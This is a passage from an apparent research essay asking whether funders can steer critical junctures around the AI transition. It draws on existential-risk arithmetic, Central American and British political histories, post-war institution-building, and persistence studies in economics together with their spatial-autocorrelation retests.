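| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 |

*Expected centuries gained by removing all of this century's risk, when the risk is 20% per century for as long as the danger lasts.*

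The dangerous century carries the same risk in every row, but the value of getting through it safely ranges from 1 to 2,000 centuries, depending on what follows. So anyone who says that the AI transition matters enormously because it is so dangerous is also making a claim about how safe the world will be afterwards.

The formula also gives the value of reducing later risk. Suppose this century carries a 20% risk and each later century carries 1%. Removing this century's risk adds 20 centuries. Cutting the later risk to 0.1% instead raises the expected total from 80 centuries to 800, a gain of 720. This seems to favour work on lasting arrangements, but the gain depends on keeping the risk low for something like a hundred thousand years. Thorstad is sceptical that institutions founded today could last, or produce successors, over very long periods. If the risk would otherwise stay at 20% per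 century, an institution that removed all of it for five centuries and then collapsed would add only five centuries.

Thorstad also doubts that the risk will fall soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would reduce the risk enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more precise argument, that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who worry about these risks blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

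Thorstad deliberately does not address the argument that advanced AI could itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This is the most important version of the hypothesis for AI strategy, so his conclusion is weakest where an AI funder would most like to use it. His model also gives a century under a permanent dictatorship the same value as a century of freedom, so a funder cannot use it to judge whether the safe condition AI might bring would be worth having.

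Critics reply that nobody needs to be confident that the risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the expected value stays very large unless one thinks there is almost no chance of cutting the risk to nearly zero. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 95% chance that it doesn't fall at all, removing this century's risk is worth about 11 centuries (0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 1). This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses outright the idea that the risk will fall. But about ten of those eleven centuries come from the 5% case, so a funder persuaded by this argument should also want to know what would make that case more likely.

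### When arrangements become harder to undo

The choice between the strategies depends mostly on how easily people could undo an arrangement, good or bad, after the transition. Changing the rates in the two-regime illustration shows this. If both rates stay as they were, early advantages fade and steady work to lower the failure rate does more good in the long run. If AI made good regimes permanent but left bad ones open to repair, every country would eventually end up with a good regime, and only the timing would be uncertain. If AI made only bad regimes permanent, a good one would last 50 years on average and then never come back, so preventing that permanence would be more urgent than improving any particular government.

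Timing matters most if both kinds of regime become permanent. Suppose the rates stay at 0.02 and 0.01 for another 20 years and then both drop to zero. A country that starts with a good regime permanently keeps about 54% of its initial advantage, while a push made one year before the rates drop keeps 97%. The best time to act is therefore just before the regimes become permanent, rather than at the start as in the urn. A foundation that expects this kind of future has a reason to save its money, provided it can tell when the change is coming and can still buy influence by then.

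A foundation that can't predict when the freeze will come could try to lower the failure rate instead. If the country has a good regime today and the freeze comes in 20 years, it has about a 70% chance of having a good regime then. Halving the failure rate until then raises that chance to about 83%. The lower rate has to last only until the freeze, and it helps whether the freeze comes in five years or fifty.

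## What political case histories show about choice and timing

All these models assume people can push in the direction they want. Political scientists have examined whether leaders at real turning points managed this, mostly by comparing countries that started out alike and ended up very different. They chose their cases knowing how each one ended, so the turning points probably look clearer in their books than they did at the time.

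### A reform that came too late

Deborah Yashar compared Costa Rica, the oldest democracy in Latin America, with Guatemala, where authoritarian governments ruled with exceptional brutality for much of the twentieth century. The two make a useful pair because their earlier histories were so similar. According to AbeBooks' *Demanding Democracy* listing, authoritarian Liberals ruled both countries for seventy years from the 1870s. Both then had a little under ten years of democratic reform, which a short-lived opposition movement ended by overthrowing the government. ("Liberals" here means politicians who favoured private land and export farming and opposed the power of the Church.)

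*Demanding democracy* (Yashar, 1997) attributes democracy's survival to its supporters' ability to redistribute the elite's property early and keep political control of the countryside, according to Open Library's summary. The junta that won Costa Rica's 1948 civil war nationalised the banks and put a 10% tax on large fortunes within two months of taking power. Guatemala's dictator fell in 1944, but the new democracy didn't pass its land reform until 1952. By then landowners had spent eight years able to organise against it, and the government fell in 1954.

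These two cases suggest that a reformer should act during the transition, while opponents are still in disarray. But with only two cases, we can't separate the effect of delay from the other differences between them. In particular, the CIA organised the coup in Guatemala, and a government that had redistributed land in 1945 might have been overthrown too.

### Five countries and their presidents

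Mahoney (2011), in *Liberalismo radical, reformista y frustrado*, the Spanish version of a 2001 article, adds the three Central American countries that Yashar left out. El Salvador's reform movement in the 1940s was moderate, like Costa Rica's, yet the country ended up under military rule, like Guatemala. Moderate movements against the dictators of Honduras and Nicaragua in 1944 changed very little. Mahoney finds Yashar's account of Costa Rica and Guatemala convincing, but he thinks the pattern across all five countries points to a much earlier juncture, when Liberal presidents decided how to convert their countries to export farming.

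He scores each country's farm programme from 1 to 3 on how much communal land it privatised, how far it favoured large estates, and how much the state forced people to work. The total can range from 3 (mildest) to 9 (most radical).

| Country | Leading Liberal presidents | Score | What happened to the programme | Later regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Barrios (1873–85) | 8 | Carried out | Military rule, 1954–86 |
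| El Salvador | Zaldívar (1876–83) | 7 | Carried out | Military rule, 1948–79 |
| Nicaragua | Zelaya (1893–1909) | 8 | Cut short by the US government | Personal dictatorship, 1936–79 |
| Honduras | Soto (1876–83) | 4 | Cut short by US fruit companies | Corrupt civilian and military strongmen, 1932–82 |
| Costa Rica | Carrillo (1838–42), Guardia (1870–82) | 4 | Carried out | Democracy since 1949 |

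*How radical each Liberal farm programme was, according to Mahoney, and the regime that followed.*

Justo Rufino Barrios of Guatemala revived a colonial system of forced labour and built a professional army, with a militia to keep order in the countryside. That left the country with rich planters, angry peasants and a powerful military. When demands for democracy grew in the twentieth century, the army took over. Costa Rica's presidents favoured small farms and never built up a strong army, so later politicians could answer similar demands by giving more people the vote.

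The presidents of Honduras and Nicaragua also made clear choices, but outsiders undid them. Marco Aurelio Soto's programme in Honduras resembled Costa Rica's, and small farmers began growing bananas for export. Then American companies moved in. By 1930 bananas made up almost 90% of exports, and the companies sometimes financed revolutions against presidents who favoured their competitors. In Nicaragua, José Santos Zelaya was following much the same course as Barrios until the United States forced him out in 1909. Mahoney thinks that without this interference Honduras could have developed like Costa Rica, and Nicaragua like Guatemala.

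American fruit companies also came to Guatemala and Costa Rica, but only after the main reforms were in place, and the companies did not reverse those reforms. This is better evidence for acting early than Yashar's pair, because similar pressure had different effects depending on when it arrived. However, the comparison covers only a handful of countries, and Guatemala and Costa Rica also had strong coffee industries under local control, which may have protected them regardless of when the fruit companies arrived.

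Mahoney finds that these presidents mostly picked the programme that would best keep them in power. None was trying to decide what kind of government his country would have two generations later. Barrios wanted an army that could beat his rivals, and he died almost seventy years before the start of the military regime that Mahoney traces back to him. The presidents' freedom to choose was also limited. Soto could adopt a mild programme partly because his conservative opponents were weak.

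Yashar and Mahoney disagree by about seventy years on when the decisive period occurred, so a planner in 1945 would have drawn opposite conclusions from their accounts. On Mahoney's account, the most important choices had been made long before. Yet he accepts that Costa Rica could not have become a democracy without the events of the 1940s. A reformer there who had given up, believing that the window had closed in the 1880s, would have made a serious mistake.

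### Influence without control

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave parliamentary seats to growing cities and votes to more of the middle class. According to research by Thomas Ertman that Capoccia describes, people had demanded reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, but the pressure rose in hard times and fell during wars and good years, rather than building steadily. Similar pressure had come and gone before without producing a reform. Ertman gives great weight to the personal choices that two Tory leaders, the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel, made in the years around 1830.

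Neither man wanted to reform Parliament. In 1829 they let Catholics sit in it, mainly to prevent unrest in Ireland, and this split their party. In November 1830 Wellington, then prime minister, declared that the existing system could hardly be improved. His government fell two weeks later, and the Whigs who replaced it passed the Act. Wellington's decisions had a large effect, and they helped bring about the reform he opposed.

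Christian democratic parties governed much of Western Europe for decades after 1945. Stathis Kalyvas found that the Catholic Church and conservative politicians, who might seem their likely founders, had both opposed creating them. In the late nineteenth century, liberal governments attacked the Church's role in schools and public life. The Church responded by organising ordinary Catholics, whom it expected to control, and conservatives accepted their help at elections. These Catholic activists then developed their own interests and leaders and formed parties. No such party emerged in France, where background conditions looked just as favourable.

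The British and Catholic cases both fit Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture, but the people making the choices did not get what they wanted. One reason is that old constraints loosen for everybody. A bishop may gain options, but so do his allies and opponents, and their responses become harder to predict. The same would be true for an AI company, a government and a campaign group that all gained unusual freedom in the same year.

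People who plan for such a year should therefore spend some effort working out how others will respond to each move. A plan that produces a decent result under several responses may be better than one that produces an excellent result only if everyone cooperates. When trustees estimate their chance of steering a juncture, they should raise the estimate much less for evidence that someone's decisions were decisive than for evidence that someone got roughly what they aimed for.

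### How much did earlier conditions decide?

Some scholars think that researchers pay too much attention to decisions made during a juncture. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons look for "critical antecedents", differences between countries that came before a shared shock and combined with people's choices to send those countries in different directions. Soifer leaves open how much the choices matter. Acemoglu and Robinson give more weight to structure and argue that a great shock mainly magnifies existing differences.

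The Black Death is their best example. Lords everywhere had the same reason to hold wages down afterwards, and English landowners tried. In 1351 Parliament capped wages at their pre-plague level, but employers desperate for workers paid more anyway. Further east, lords had somewhat larger estates and were better organised, and peasants had smaller towns to escape to. Over the next few centuries those lords tied peasants to the land.

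On this account, lords in both places wanted roughly the same thing and got it where they were already stronger, so the West's freer labour did not come from wiser choices by its lords. The plague would then be a poor example of a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, despite its huge effects, because little suggests that a different decision by any one lord or king would have changed the result.

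Capoccia agrees that earlier conditions limit what people can do and that historians have to reconstruct them carefully, but he argues that these conditions often leave the result open. Public support for a reform can go unused for decades until a politician builds a coalition around it, as in Britain before 1832. A change can also fail narrowly even when most conditions favour it. When several groups respond to each other, as the Church and the conservatives did, they may produce a result that none of them preferred, so knowing what each group wanted would not have been enough to predict it.

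This is a convincing answer to the view that conditions determine everything, but it rests on cases in which choices clearly mattered and doesn't show how common such cases are. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, suggest treating the amount of free choice as an empirical question for each juncture. Other researchers count a period as a juncture only if people's choices were largely free. This makes the concept cleaner, but then the existence of critical junctures can't be evidence that choices usually matter.

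If the structural view is right, the work done before a window opens matters most. A shock that magnifies small differences would also magnify small improvements, so a modest gain in the independence of courts or the skill of regulators could be very valuable later. But it is hard to know which gains to pursue. Nobody in 1340 had any reason to think that the size of towns in Poland would affect the freedom of peasants two centuries later.

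Early work is also not always the better use of money. Suppose a country with strong courts has an 80% chance of staying free through a crisis, and a country with weak courts has a 30% chance. A well-run campaign during the crisis adds 10 percentage points in either country. The courts, which add 50 points, explain most of the difference between the two countries. But if building strong courts takes 25 years and running the campaign takes one, at the same cost per year, the courts add 2 points per year of spending and the campaign adds 10. The courts become the better investment only if they last through more than five such crises. These numbers are invented, but they show how a historian and a funder could agree about what caused an outcome and still disagree about what to fund.

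### Slow change and repeated collapse

Both sides in this dispute are mainly interested in sudden change. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen drew attention to institutions that become almost unrecognisable without a crisis. One way this happens is layering, in which people add new rules to old ones. The Reform Act of 1832 left most British men, and all women, without a vote. Further acts in 1867, 1884, 1918 and 1928 gradually extended the vote to almost every adult. Studying only the crisis of 1832 would therefore miss most of Britain's move to democracy.

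Rules can also stay the same while the world changes around them, which political scientists call drift. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990 while prices rose by almost half, so its value fell by about a third without Congress voting to cut it. AI law could drift in the same way. If a law covers only systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with less, the law will protect people less each year.

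In conversion, people put an existing rule to a new use, as when national judges used Article 177 to challenge their own governments' policies. This can help or harm the people who wrote the rule. A safety board with the power to delay a product might use that power mainly to protect an established company from its competitors.

Capoccia accepts that slow transformations of this kind are very common, and that critical junctures explain little about them. If rival groups are always reshaping an institution, the circumstances of its founding matter less than which groups continue to contest it. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to win a good settlement during a brief window and then move on. A funder who pays for the drafting of a new AI law should probably also expect to pay for years of lawyers, inspectors and amendments.

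Sometimes a juncture doesn't lead to any stable arrangement. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo studied countries where governments often replace formal rules or fail to enforce them. People there come to expect new rules to fail too, so they don't invest in skills or organisations that depend on them. Few people would then lose much from another change, so the rules are easy to overturn and the expectation proves correct.

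In 1947 Juan Perón's allies in Congress removed most of the judges on Argentina's Supreme Court. The military government that overthrew Perón in 1955 replaced the whole court, including his appointees, and new regimes did the same in 1966, 1973, 1976 and 1983. Perón's purge started a practice of replacing judges that lasted longer than his own appointments.

The earlier illustration of good and bad regimes assumed a constant failure rate, but Levitsky and Murillo's argument implies that each failure can make the next more likely. A rushed victory may therefore do lasting damage even if opponents quickly reverse it. If AI companies expect the next government to repeal a safety law, they have little reason to hire people or redesign their products to comply with it, so they will lose almost nothing if it is repealed. A weaker law that both main parties accept may do more good over twenty years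 than a strict one repealed after two.

### Two plans for the post-war world

If a window may be short, it seems sensible to have a plan ready before it opens. For example, John Maynard Keynes at the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury began drafting plans in 1941 for the world's monetary system after the Second World War. Their governments published the rival plans in 1943 and spent the next year settling their differences. When delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, they needed only three weeks to agree on the founding documents of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

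The United States had much less time to prepare its plan for controlling atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, began work in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman as his negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations that June, after adding penalties for violators that no country could veto. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and in 1949 the Soviet Union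 tested its own bomb.

Three years of preparation helped the British and American governments reach an agreement quickly, but bargaining power did more to determine which agreement they reached. Keynes's plan was as ready as White's, and it largely lost. Keynes wanted an international clearing union that would put pressure on countries with large trade surpluses as well as those with deficits. The United States had by far the largest surplus and refused. Britain needed American money, so it gave way.

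The Soviet Union was in a much stronger position in 1946 than Britain had been in 1944, because it could refuse the American offer and build its own bomb. More time might not have helped. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb before anybody used it, and they rejected the idea. An approach then might have created more trust, but Stalin was already running a bomb programme and may never have accepted foreign inspectors. If so, no draft would have won Soviet agreement, and the 1946 attempt did not come close to succeeding.

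A third plan from the same period is a better test of readiness, because it also had years of preparation and broad support. American and British officials had discussed a world trade organisation during the war, and more than fifty countries signed its charter in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it. Instead, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments had adopted as a stopgap, remained the basis of world trade rules until 1995. Governments later founded Intelsat, the satellite consortium, on interim terms too. A temporary agreement can apparently last for decades if governments find it useful and can't agree on anything better.

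A plan also depends on people accepting its diagnosis of what went wrong. Capoccia summarises research by Mark Blyth on the Great Depression and the economic troubles of the 1970s. Blyth argues that people can't tell from economic damage which kind of crisis they are in. Powerful groups compete to define the crisis, and the winners then propose institutions to solve the problem as they have defined it. States won this contest in the 1930s, and business groups won it in the 1970s by persuading others that fighting inflation served their interests too. After an AI accident, people might similarly blame a careless company, weak security, foreign spies or the speed of the whole industry, and each diagnosis would favour a different prepared plan.

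Readiness therefore seems to explain how fast people can act once they are willing, and whose draft they start from. It explains much less about whether those who can block a plan will accept it. Drafting costs little compared with most ways of influencing a government, so it can be worth doing even when it is fairly unlikely to succeed. But a group preparing an AI treaty should ask early which governments could refuse to sign, and what they would do instead. If those governments could build the technology alone, some of the drafting money might be better spent on making that option less attractive.

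Even the successful plan, Bretton Woods, didn't last as intended. It tied other currencies to the dollar, and the dollar to gold. President Nixon ended the link to gold in 1971, and the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed within two years. The IMF survived by taking on other work, especially lending to countries in financial crises.

### How often deliberate efforts succeed

Famous cases can't show how often people who set out to change history succeed. In *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?*, Harris (2019) drew on historical debates and statistical research for a broader answer. Harris wrote the review for the Sentience Institute, which studies how to widen people's moral concern, particularly for animals, and so asked whether a small group of thoughtful people, such as one charity, can move events in the direction it intends. Long-term trends, luck, and private decisions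 that outsiders can hardly influence are all reasons to doubt that it can.

The First World War shows how luck can matter a great deal without giving anyone control. Of the six conspirators sent to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, five did nothing, and the sixth could shoot him only because his procession changed its route. Some historians think there might have been no war in 1914 if the archduke had lived, while others think alliances and militarism had made a war likely anyway. If the first group is right, events could have gone differently that summer, but a peace campaigner could hardly have planned for a change of route. After studying such cases, Harris gave more weight to chance than before and saw this as a reason to think deliberate change is harder.

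American environmentalism is a more encouraging case. In 1962 Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* warned the public about pesticides, and historians widely agree that it had a large effect on opinion and law. The research group Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that Carson brought the modern environmental movement and pesticide regulation forward by between one and ten years. Harris finds ten years unlikely, because growing wealth, new pollution and student activism were also contributing to these changes. Achieving such changes a few years earlier can save many lives, but it would alter the long-term outcome only if something became hard to reverse in the meantime.

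The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged some part of the status quo between 1800 and 1945. Of these, 26 (49%) won new advantages for the people they represented, while 22 won neither advantages nor recognition. In a later review of published research, Paul Burstein and April Linton found that 31% of interest groups and movement organisations had a substantial effect on policy, compared with 15% of political parties. But when Katrin Uba partly repeated their analysis with 244 movement organisations and parties, she found a direct effect in 52% of cases.

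Most of these successes needed outside help. In another review that Harris describes, 47 of the 50 significant positive effects of social movements depended on other conditions. A comparison of environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland found that protest never changed policy without allies in government or favourable public opinion. A campaign can sometimes create those conditions, but doing so usually takes longer than the campaign itself. These findings fit Soifer's point that people need both an opening and the means to use it.

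Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined economic growth after national leaders died. Growth varied considerably more than usual around these deaths, which suggests that individual leaders matter, but the average change was almost exactly zero. Replacing a leader at random therefore changes the future without predictably improving it. Anyone who hopes to steer a country or an AI company through its leader needs good reasons to think that this particular person would act well.

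Harris concludes that small groups can influence history significantly, which is reasonable, but the evidence supports it only loosely. Harris relied mostly on summaries of the historical debates, and notes that historians rarely say whether an event would have happened without a given person. The statistics come mainly from the United States, and from groups prominent enough to leave records. Thousands of smaller groups that achieved nothing are missing, so a new organisation shouldn't expect Gamson's 49%. Success in these studies usually means a law or concession won within a few years. The studies did not measure whether it was still in force fifty years later, or had come to serve another purpose.

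## What statistical studies show about the persistence of the past

Economists have tried to measure directly whether an event still matters centuries later. They compare hundreds of towns or districts, rather than the five countries Mahoney compared, and look for traces of the event in what people there earn, believe or vote for today. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a blog post about a review of this research, covers studies of causal effects that last at least a decade and explain differences between places. In leading economics and political science journals between 2000 and 2021, half of the causal arguments spanned decades and 47% spanned centuries.

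The basic calculation is a regression, which fits an equation like this one to all the places at once:

outcome today = a + b × past exposure + other features of the place + error

The number b is the difference in today's outcome associated with one more unit of exposure to the old event. The event may not have caused that difference, because the exposed places could already have been different. If officials took forced labourers mainly from poor villages, those villages might be poor today even if no one had been taken. A researcher therefore has to argue that exposure was effectively random, at least among otherwise similar places.

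### Forced labour, slave raids and pogroms

Under the mita, which ran from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Officials chose districts by altitude and distance from the mines. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of one stretch of the mita's boundary in the Peruvian Andes. Along this stretch, both sides had the same altitude and ethnic make-up, and the same tax rates just before the mita began. Dell estimates that households on the mita side now consume about 25% less, and that stunted growth is about 6 percentage points more common among their children.

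Dell also suggests that the effect outlasted the mines because of differences in land ownership and roads. The Spanish state didn't want landowners competing for its miners, so it restricted large estates in mita districts, where communities held land in common. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and many lost their land. Landowners outside the mita area had secure titles and the connections to get roads built. The estates disappeared in the 1970s, but small farmers there still use the roads to reach markets.

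Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, matched survey answers from about 20,000 people in 17 African countries with estimates of how many slaves traders had taken from each person's ethnic group. Late in the trade, people often tricked or kidnapped those they knew into slavery. Relatives or friends had sold almost 20% of the 144 former slaves whom a missionary interviewed in Sierra Leone in the 1840s. Members of the groups that lost the most people now trust their relatives, neighbours and local councils less. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in slave exports goes with a fall of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations in trust.

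Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast to argue that the slave trade caused this distrust. Groups near the sea lost more people, and since Africans south of the Sahara had no overseas trade before the slave ships came, there is no obvious other reason why living near the sea would make them distrustful. In Asia and Europe, where there was no such slave trade, they found no significant link between trust and distance from the coast. If they are right, the effect is real but modest. Based on their figures, slave exports account for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

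During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them, while other towns spared their Jewish communities. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, found that the towns with plague-era pogroms also had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party and more deportations after 1933. The link with interwar violence is about 0.11 standard deviations. They treat the medieval pogroms as a sign of a local hatred that parents passed on to their children for 600 years, not as the cause of the modern violence. This hatred persisted less in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

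### Cities that grew back

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein, describes a shock that had much less lasting effect. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, and some cities lost up to half of their people to death or flight, while others were almost untouched. The typical bombed city regained its earlier relative size within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima was back on its pre-war growth path by about 1975. If cities grow because they are already large, the worst-hit ones should have fallen behind permanently.

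The cities' recovery looks like a shock whose effects faded, but it is also evidence of persistence, since the pattern of large and small cities survived enormous destruction. People may have come back because of harbours and flat land, or because they still owned plots there and expected their neighbours to return. The bombing may have had less lasting effects than the mita because it destroyed buildings but left most property rights intact, whereas the mita determined for centuries who could own large estates. Two cases can't settle that, but they suggest that the size of a shock is a poor guide to how long its effects will last.

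### When twenty villages are really two

Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. In a hypothetical pair of valleys with ten villages each, everyone in the eastern valley speaks one dialect and grows apples, while everyone in the western valley speaks another and grows pears. Dialect predicts fruit perfectly across the twenty villages. If each village had chosen independently, with ten going each way on both matters, a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 92,000 times. But if villages copy their neighbours, there were only two decisions about dialect and two about fruit. If each valley made both decisions by coin toss, a perfect match would occur a quarter of the time.

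Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show that two unrelated variables can appear strongly related when each varies smoothly across a map. They simulated 250 towns scattered over a square and gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". The two variables were independent random noise that varied smoothly across the map. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), is above about 2 in either direction. That should happen by chance about 5% of the time. In these simulations it happened 38% of the time, and 8% of the results were above 4, a level that would normally seem overwhelming.

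Real maps also have broad trends, which make the problem worse. Many things in Italy change from north to south, so almost any two of them will appear related.

### How the famous results held up

In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), the economist Morgan Kelly retested 25 studies from leading journals. After three basic checks for spatial trends, the effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. Studies with clever designs, such as natural experiments, tended to do no better than simple comparisons. In the VoxEU column *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly advises caution about any study that does not report a Moran statistic, which measures how closely the unexplained part of the outcome in one place resembles that in neighbouring places.

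Conley and Kelly then tested 30 studies with a more demanding method. They first replaced each historical variable with artificial noise that was equally clustered geographically. A sound method should produce an "effect" in about 5% of these fakes, but the original studies' methods typically did so in 27% of them. They then removed the broad geographical patterns from the real data and divided each map into a few large regions, usually four, so that each village no longer counted as separate evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level.

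| Study | Result retested | Original p-value | With a simple spatial trend | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | Household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Nunn and Wantchekon | Trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Voigtländer and Voth | Nazi vote share | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

*Conley and Kelly's retests of the three studies. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.*

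One of the two surviving studies links the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition to lower incomes in Spain today. The other links trust to folk tales in which tricksters get punished, which are not really a historical event. Even the Inquisition result was no longer significant under a second method that allows the effect to differ between regions. In two-thirds of the studies that Conley and Kelly could split by region, at least one region showed the opposite effect from the full sample.

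Defenders of this research have some good replies. Broadstreet's reviewers point out that many papers already correct for spatial autocorrelation. Nunn and Wantchekon, for example, allowed for similarity between places up to five degrees apart. But Africa spans about 70 degrees in each direction, and Kelly considers such short cut-offs inadequate. Voigtländer and Voth have a stronger defence because they also matched each town with others nearby, which removes most broad trends. Their result came closest of the three to surviving.

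Conley and Kelly also retested only one regression from each paper. From Dell's they chose the one on household consumption, although Dell had warned that the consumption survey was too small for flexible models. The evidence on stunting comes from a census of schoolchildren's heights that covers about four times as many districts, so it is probably the better test of whether the mita still has effects.

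The retest is also hard to pass. With four regions, a t-statistic has to reach about 3.2 rather than 2, so a real effect of moderate size would often fail. Conley and Kelly say that a failed test does not prove an effect is absent: "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". The original papers were therefore much too confident, but the retest does not show that the mita or the slave trade had no lasting effects.

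### The size of a typical effect

In *Persistence*, Jaime Sevilla reran analyses from seven papers, including the studies on Africa and Germany described above, to find out whether people who try to change a culture today could expect the change to last. On average, places that differed by one standard deviation in their history differed by about 0.28 standard deviations in the later outcome. Some of that gap is probably due to coincidence or other causes. Estimates designed to isolate cause and effect averaged 0.11.

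An effect of 0.11 would move a typical place from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. It would account for about 1% of the differences between places (0.11² ≈ 0.012), and Nunn and Wantchekon's figures imply roughly the same share.

Five of the seven papers have a causal estimate, but only two of these estimates are statistically significant. Those two supply about 99% of the average because it gives more weight to precise estimates. One is the effect of the slave trade on trust. When Sevilla left out respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, as Kelly had done, the estimate shrank to 0.03 and was no longer significant. Sevilla still believes the result because those countries provide a quarter of the sample, but a finding about Africa is fragile if it depends on three neighbouring countries.

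The other estimate comes from Italy, where cities that governed themselves in the twelfth century were more likely to win a gold medal for resisting the fascists in 1943–45. The paper Sevilla was checking used the medals only as a side measure, and he ran the causal test on them himself. The paper's main measures, such as the number of charities and cheating in school exams, held up less well.

Sevilla thought the cleanest correlation was between the medieval Western Church and individualism. The theory is that the Church broke up extended families by banning cousin marriage. The link between individualism and how long the Church had been present is 0.49 standard deviations across countries, 0.12 among the children of immigrants in Europe, and only 0.03 across European regions. It is hard to say which figure a planner should use, and none comes from a natural experiment.

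Sevilla concludes that the seven papers give "moderate evidence" of lasting causal effects that parents pass on to their children. This seems slightly generous, because he deliberately focused on the results that best survived his checks, and Conley and Kelly's harsher tests came later. One can reasonably believe that some old events still have effects while doubting almost any particular estimate of their size.

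### Long causes and short windows

None of the three famous studies cleanly tests whether a short period can determine the long-term future. The mita ran for 239 years, and Dell measured consumption 189 years after it ended. The time component of Capoccia and Kelemen's score would be negative (ln(189/239) ≈ −0.23), so the mita as a whole would not count as a critical juncture. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years, and Nunn and Wantchekon measured trust about a century after it ended. The plague pogroms were brief enough, but Voigtländer and Voth treat them as a symptom of older antisemitism.

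A historian could instead date the juncture to 1573–1578, when Spanish officials fixed the mita's boundaries. Its effects would then have lasted more than four centuries. But later officials enforced those boundaries for over two hundred years, and nobody can say what effect the original decision would have had without that enforcement.

The method is also badly suited to finding out whether people can steer a juncture. For a fair comparison, researchers need events that struck places for reasons unconnected with the later outcome. The viceroy who set up the mita, for example, wanted silver. The more convincingly Dell shows that the mita's boundary had nothing to do with future prosperity, the less the case can reveal about someone who sets out to make a region prosperous. A fair comparison also does not prove that the viceroy had a real choice about where to draw the boundary.

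The gap that Dell describes might have closed if Peru had given peasants secure land titles in the nineteenth century, or built more roads in the old mita districts in the twentieth. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, criticise some persistence studies for compressing history, leaving the mechanism vague and failing to recognise institutional change, or "anti-persistence". A funder might reasonably conclude from Dell that an early harm lasts when nobody repairs it, which is a reason to keep some money for repairs.

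Comparisons between places also miss any effect that all of them shared. If the mita made all of Peru poorer, comparing neighbouring districts would not reveal it. AI may reach most countries within a few years of each other, and then economists would have no unaffected country to compare with the rest.

We can learn even less from the data about how long effects will continue. When Sevilla plotted the size of each effect against the number of years it had lasted, he saw no pattern, but seven studies are too few to show one. Nunn and Wantchekon accept that the effect on trust may still be dying out. They cite researchers who found that, after reunification, East Germans were more in favour of government intervention than West Germans. Germany had been divided for 45 years, and the researchers expected the difference to disappear in another 20 to 40.

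Effects can last much longer than their causes, as when a treaty signed in a day lasts for decades. If they generally lasted about as long as their causes, the slave trade would stop affecting trust around the year 2300, and a decisive year in AI development would stop having effects within another year or so. Still, none of these studies follows an effect for anything close to the thousands of years that some people expect an AI settlement to last.

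### The shocks that nobody studies

Researchers usually start with a difference they can see today and look for its origin. They have much less reason to study a famine or an invasion that seems to have left no trace, and journals have less reason to publish the result. An example with mostly invented numbers shows how much this can distort the published evidence. Suppose there were 1,000 old shocks, of which 100 left a lasting mark. Researchers test them all and detect half of the real effects, which gives 50 true findings. With a 5% false-positive rate, they also find 45 effects that do not exist. If journals publish only these 95 results, every published shock appears to have had a lasting effect, although 900 of the 1,000 shocks faded. With the 27% false-positive rate that Conley and Kelly found to be typical, there would be 243 false findings, almost five for every true one.

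The same problem can arise within a single paper when a researcher can choose among several outcomes. In the German data, the plague pogroms predict the Nazi vote in 1928 but not in 1933, and are not significantly related to the anti-Jewish riots of 1819. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the old hatred surfaced only under certain conditions and that the Nazis' later growth had other causes. Sevilla was not persuaded. Their explanation may be true, but it is difficult to test because it can account for both the presence and the absence of a link.

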